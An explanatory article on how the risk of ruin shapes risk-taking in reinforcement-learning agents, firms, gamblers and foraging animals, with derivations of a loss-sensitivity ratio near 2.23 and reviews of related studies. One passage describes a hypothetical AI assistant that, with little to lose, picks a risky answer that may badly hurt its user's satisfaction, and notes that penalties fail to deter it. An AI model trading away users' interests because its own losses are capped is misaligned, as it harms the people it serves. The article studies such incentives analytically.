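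Near ruin, the agent avoids risk when things are improving and seeks it when they are getting worse, even though its objective is the same in both cases. This pattern resembles the reflection effect.

### Where the loss sensitivity of 2.23 comes from

Chen also defines a loss sensitivity, the value lost after a bad result divided by the value gained after a good one:

λ(S) = [V(S) − V(S − l)] / [V(S + w) − V(S)].

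In the growth example it peaks near the edge of the safe zone and settles at about 2.23 far from ruin, close to the 2.25 that Tversky and Kahneman estimated for people. Chen derives this limit exactly. Far from ruin the agent always takes the risky action, so the value approaches 102. Let h(S) be the remaining shortfall, 102 − V(S). Substituting it into the value equation cancels the rewards and leaves

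h(S) = γ[p h(S + w) + (1 − p) h(S − l)].

A shortfall that follows this rule and dies away shrinks by a constant factor z for each distance w. With r = l/w, the factor must satisfy

γ[pz + (1 − p)z⁻ʳ] = 1.

The left side is a convex function of z that grows without limit as z approaches 0 and equals γ, which is below 1, at z = 1. Exactly one z between 0 and 1 therefore fits. The loss sensitivity approaches

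(z⁻ʳ − 1)/(1 − z).

In the example, z is about 0.6. If the shortfall is 10, a win cuts it to 6 and a loss raises it to about 18.9, so the ratio of the increase to the decrease is 8.9/4, or about 2.23.

The ratio matches people's less closely than it appears to. The loss in this example is 1.25 times the size of the win, so even a linear value function would give a ratio of 1.25. With equal wins and losses the formula gives 2.14, but it gives 1.55 if the chance of winning is 55% and 4.34 if it is 80%. The ratio also doesn't describe the agent's choices, since an agent with a loss sensitivity of 2.23 takes the risky action every time when it is far from ruin. Chen likewise warns against reading the ratio as an estimate of the psychological ratio.

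The calculations hold up well within the model. Chen solved 495 configurations, and the formula fitted the 343 growth solutions with a median error of 0.14%. A Q-learning agent that didn't know the transition probabilities learned values that correlated with the exact ones at 0.98 in growth and 1.00 in decline. The safe and gambling zones also appeared in its results. Random noise in the transitions, up to half the size of the loss, moved the limit by less than 10%.

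### How an offset changes the value of ruin

A survival bonus of b per step is equivalent to a penalty of b/(1 − γ) for ending the episode, so a bonus of 1 per step lowers the effective value of ruin from −100 to −120. This doesn't change the agent's behavior in the growth example, because the agent already avoids every risk of ruin.

A large enough living penalty changes the agent's behaviour. A penalty of 5 per step raises the effective ruin value from −100 to 0. With one unit left, gambling is then worth at least 36 on the original rewards, compared with about 29 for the cautious policy, so the agent gambles even though it is next to ruin. The 30-state safe zone remains only while the effective ruin value is below about −32.

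In decline, the ruin value matters even more. Chen found that the agent gambled in the states nearest ruin in all 69 decline configurations. But if the ruin value in the example above were −100 instead of −100,000, the agent would not gamble there. Losing 16 per step forever has a discounted value of −320, so ruin at −100 is the better outcome. In the 16 states nearest ruin, the safe step into ruin is worth −111 and the gamble about −125. A survival bonus of 15 per step lowers the effective ruin value to −400, and the agent then gambles in all 16 states to avoid ruin.

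The reversal between growth and decline occurs only if the ruin value is bad enough. With a ruin value of −100,000 in both examples, the reversal remains, but with −100, the agent plays safe near ruin in both. This can't be predicted from the loss sensitivity far from ruin, because its formula includes neither an offset nor the ruin value. Chen varied the ruin value in 12 configurations and found no effect on the limit.

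### Losses that someone else pays

Chen's agent bears the full loss of 30 even if it has only one unit left. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that can lose no more than it has. Economists call this limited liability, and it gives the agent another reason to gamble.

In one of their examples, an agent with $1 chooses each round between a certain $1 and an even chance of winning or losing $10. The gamble averages zero, but a loss costs this agent only $1. In a three-round game, gambling first leaves the agent with an expected $6.88, compared with $6.50 if it takes the certain dollar first. In a ten-round game, taking the certain dollar first is better, because an early loss forfeits too many later rounds. More generally, they prove that a poor agent near the end of its task ignores how bad the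 bad outcomes are, while a rich enough agent picks the action with the highest average payoff.

Penalties may fail to deter a risk-neutral agent when ruin limits how much it can lose. In one example, an AI assistant loses its user once the user's accumulated satisfaction, currently 10, runs out. A detailed answer has a 5% chance of reducing satisfaction by 100 and otherwise raises it by 10. A moderate answer has a 10% chance of reducing it by 20 and otherwise also raises it by 10. The moderate answer has the better average, 7 against 4.5. But if this is the last exchange and the assistant can lose only 10, the detailed answer has the better average, 9 against 8. Increasing the penalty from 100 to 1,000 makes no difference, because the assistant would still lose only 10.

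Jarne Ornia and colleagues conclude that the designer has to reward alternatives instead, and they can guarantee success only if some alternative shares no outcomes with the action to avoid. Their conclusion depends on the cap also applying to the designer's penalties. A separate, uncapped penalty for ruin would act like Chen's ruin value and could deter the agent.

They also gave the coin game to five language models, in a test they describe as qualitative. Three reasoning models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) gambled in the three-round game when told to take their time, but took the certain dollar when told to answer quickly. All five models took the certain dollar in the ten-round game. These ten-round answers are weak evidence of careful planning, because Gemini 2.5 Pro's working counted a loss as the full $10, although it had correctly capped the loss in the three-round game.

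*Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that language models generally took less risk as a game became more expensive to play, though how much less varied between models. The models it tested are now well behind the best ones.

### Firms and banks close to insolvency

Economists have long expected limited liability to make failing firms reckless, because shareholders keep the winnings from a last gamble and creditors bear most of the losses. They call this gambling for resurrection. But a firm with good prospects also has future profits to protect.

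*Risk vs. Profit-Potential* (Radner and Shepp, 1996) models a firm that maximises its expected discounted dividends until bankruptcy. Its best policy is to take the least risk per unit of expected profit when its cash reserve is low, and more as the reserve grows. This resembles Chen's growth regime, except that the firm pays out everything above a set reserve, so it eventually goes bankrupt with probability one.

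The evidence from American banks is mixed. Sharma and Banerjee (2022), in *Risk-Shifting, Regulation, and Government Assistance*, studied savings and loan associations, which specialised in home loans. After the government tightened regulation and cut support in 1989, shareholder-owned associations moved towards safe assets more than mutual ones did. Sharma and Banerjee infer that the shareholder-owned associations had been shifting risk to their creditors. *Risk-Shifting by Federally Insured Commercial Banks* found that between 1985 and 1994, undercapitalised banks shifted risk to the federal deposit insurer more effectively than other banks did.

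Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz (2019), in *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?*, looked at the same years and at 2005–2014, and found that distressed banks did the opposite of gambling by slowing their lending, issuing shares and cutting dividends. The studies measure different things, so both could be right. A bank can reduce its lending and still leave the insurer with more risk because it has so little capital left. Still, Ben-David and colleagues' results show that being close to failure isn't enough to make a bank gamble.

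### Gamblers and hungry birds

Average gains also affect how much risk is best in a classic gambling problem, where a player has $5 and cares only about reaching $10. If each bet wins with probability 0.45, staking everything at once succeeds 45% of the time, while betting $1 at a time succeeds only 27% of the time. If each bet wins with probability 0.55, staking everything succeeds 55% of the time and betting $1 at a time succeeds 73% of the time. Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved that bold play is best when the odds are unfavourable. Pontiggia, in *Two-person red-and-black with bet-dependent win probabilities*, credits Ross with the proof that minimum bets are best when the odds are fair or favourable.

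Biologists reached a similar idea by studying small birds in winter, which must store enough energy by dusk to survive the night. Suppose a bird needs 12 units of energy and expects to gather 10. Its chance of surviving is about 2% if its total has a standard deviation of 1, and about 31% if the standard deviation is 4. If it expects to gather 14 units, those chances become 98% and 69%. The energy budget rule therefore predicts that a bird should choose the variable food source when it expects to fall short and the steady one otherwise. *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* describes the early experiment behind the rule, in which yellow-eyed juncos preferred a steady feeder when they had plenty of energy and a variable one when they were short of it.

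Later evidence for the predicted switch is weaker. *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging* (Houston and Rosenström, 2023) cites a count in which only 10 of 35 studies found it. Houston and Rosenström also stress that low reserves alone don't justify gambling, as Chen's growth example confirms.

Mallpress, Fawcett and colleagues, in *Risk Attitudes in a Changing Environment*, model an animal that starves if its reserves reach zero and reproduces when they reach an upper threshold. Conditions change at random but tend to persist. The animal can accept a gamble whose average payoff equals its current gain or loss of energy.

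In very bad conditions the animal should gamble, because steady losses will probably starve it before conditions improve. In moderately bad conditions it can wait for them to improve. In very good conditions it will probably reproduce without taking risks, but in moderately good ones it should gamble to reproduce before conditions worsen. A gain or loss of a given size is less likely in moderate conditions than in extreme ones, so the model reproduces both the reflection effect and its reversal at low probabilities. But if the animal loses energy on average over the long run, it should gamble in all conditions, and if it gains energy on average, it should always avoid risk.

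The preferences in Mallpress and colleagues' model are weak, and Chen's model has no framing effects or probability weighting. Neither Mallpress and colleagues nor Chen claim that their model is the right explanation of human behaviour. People in Kahneman and Tversky's experiments also faced one-off hypothetical choices, with no ruin to avoid. In *Clarifying the relationship between prospect theory and risk-sensitive foraging theory*, Houston, Fawcett and colleagues (2014) object that earlier attempts to derive prospect theory from foraging give no rational reason for the reference point.

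Models of animals also have a natural zero, because a dead animal produces no more offspring. A living animal can't expect fewer than zero, so it never gains by dying. A reward function doesn't guarantee this, since it can make continuing worth less than termination.
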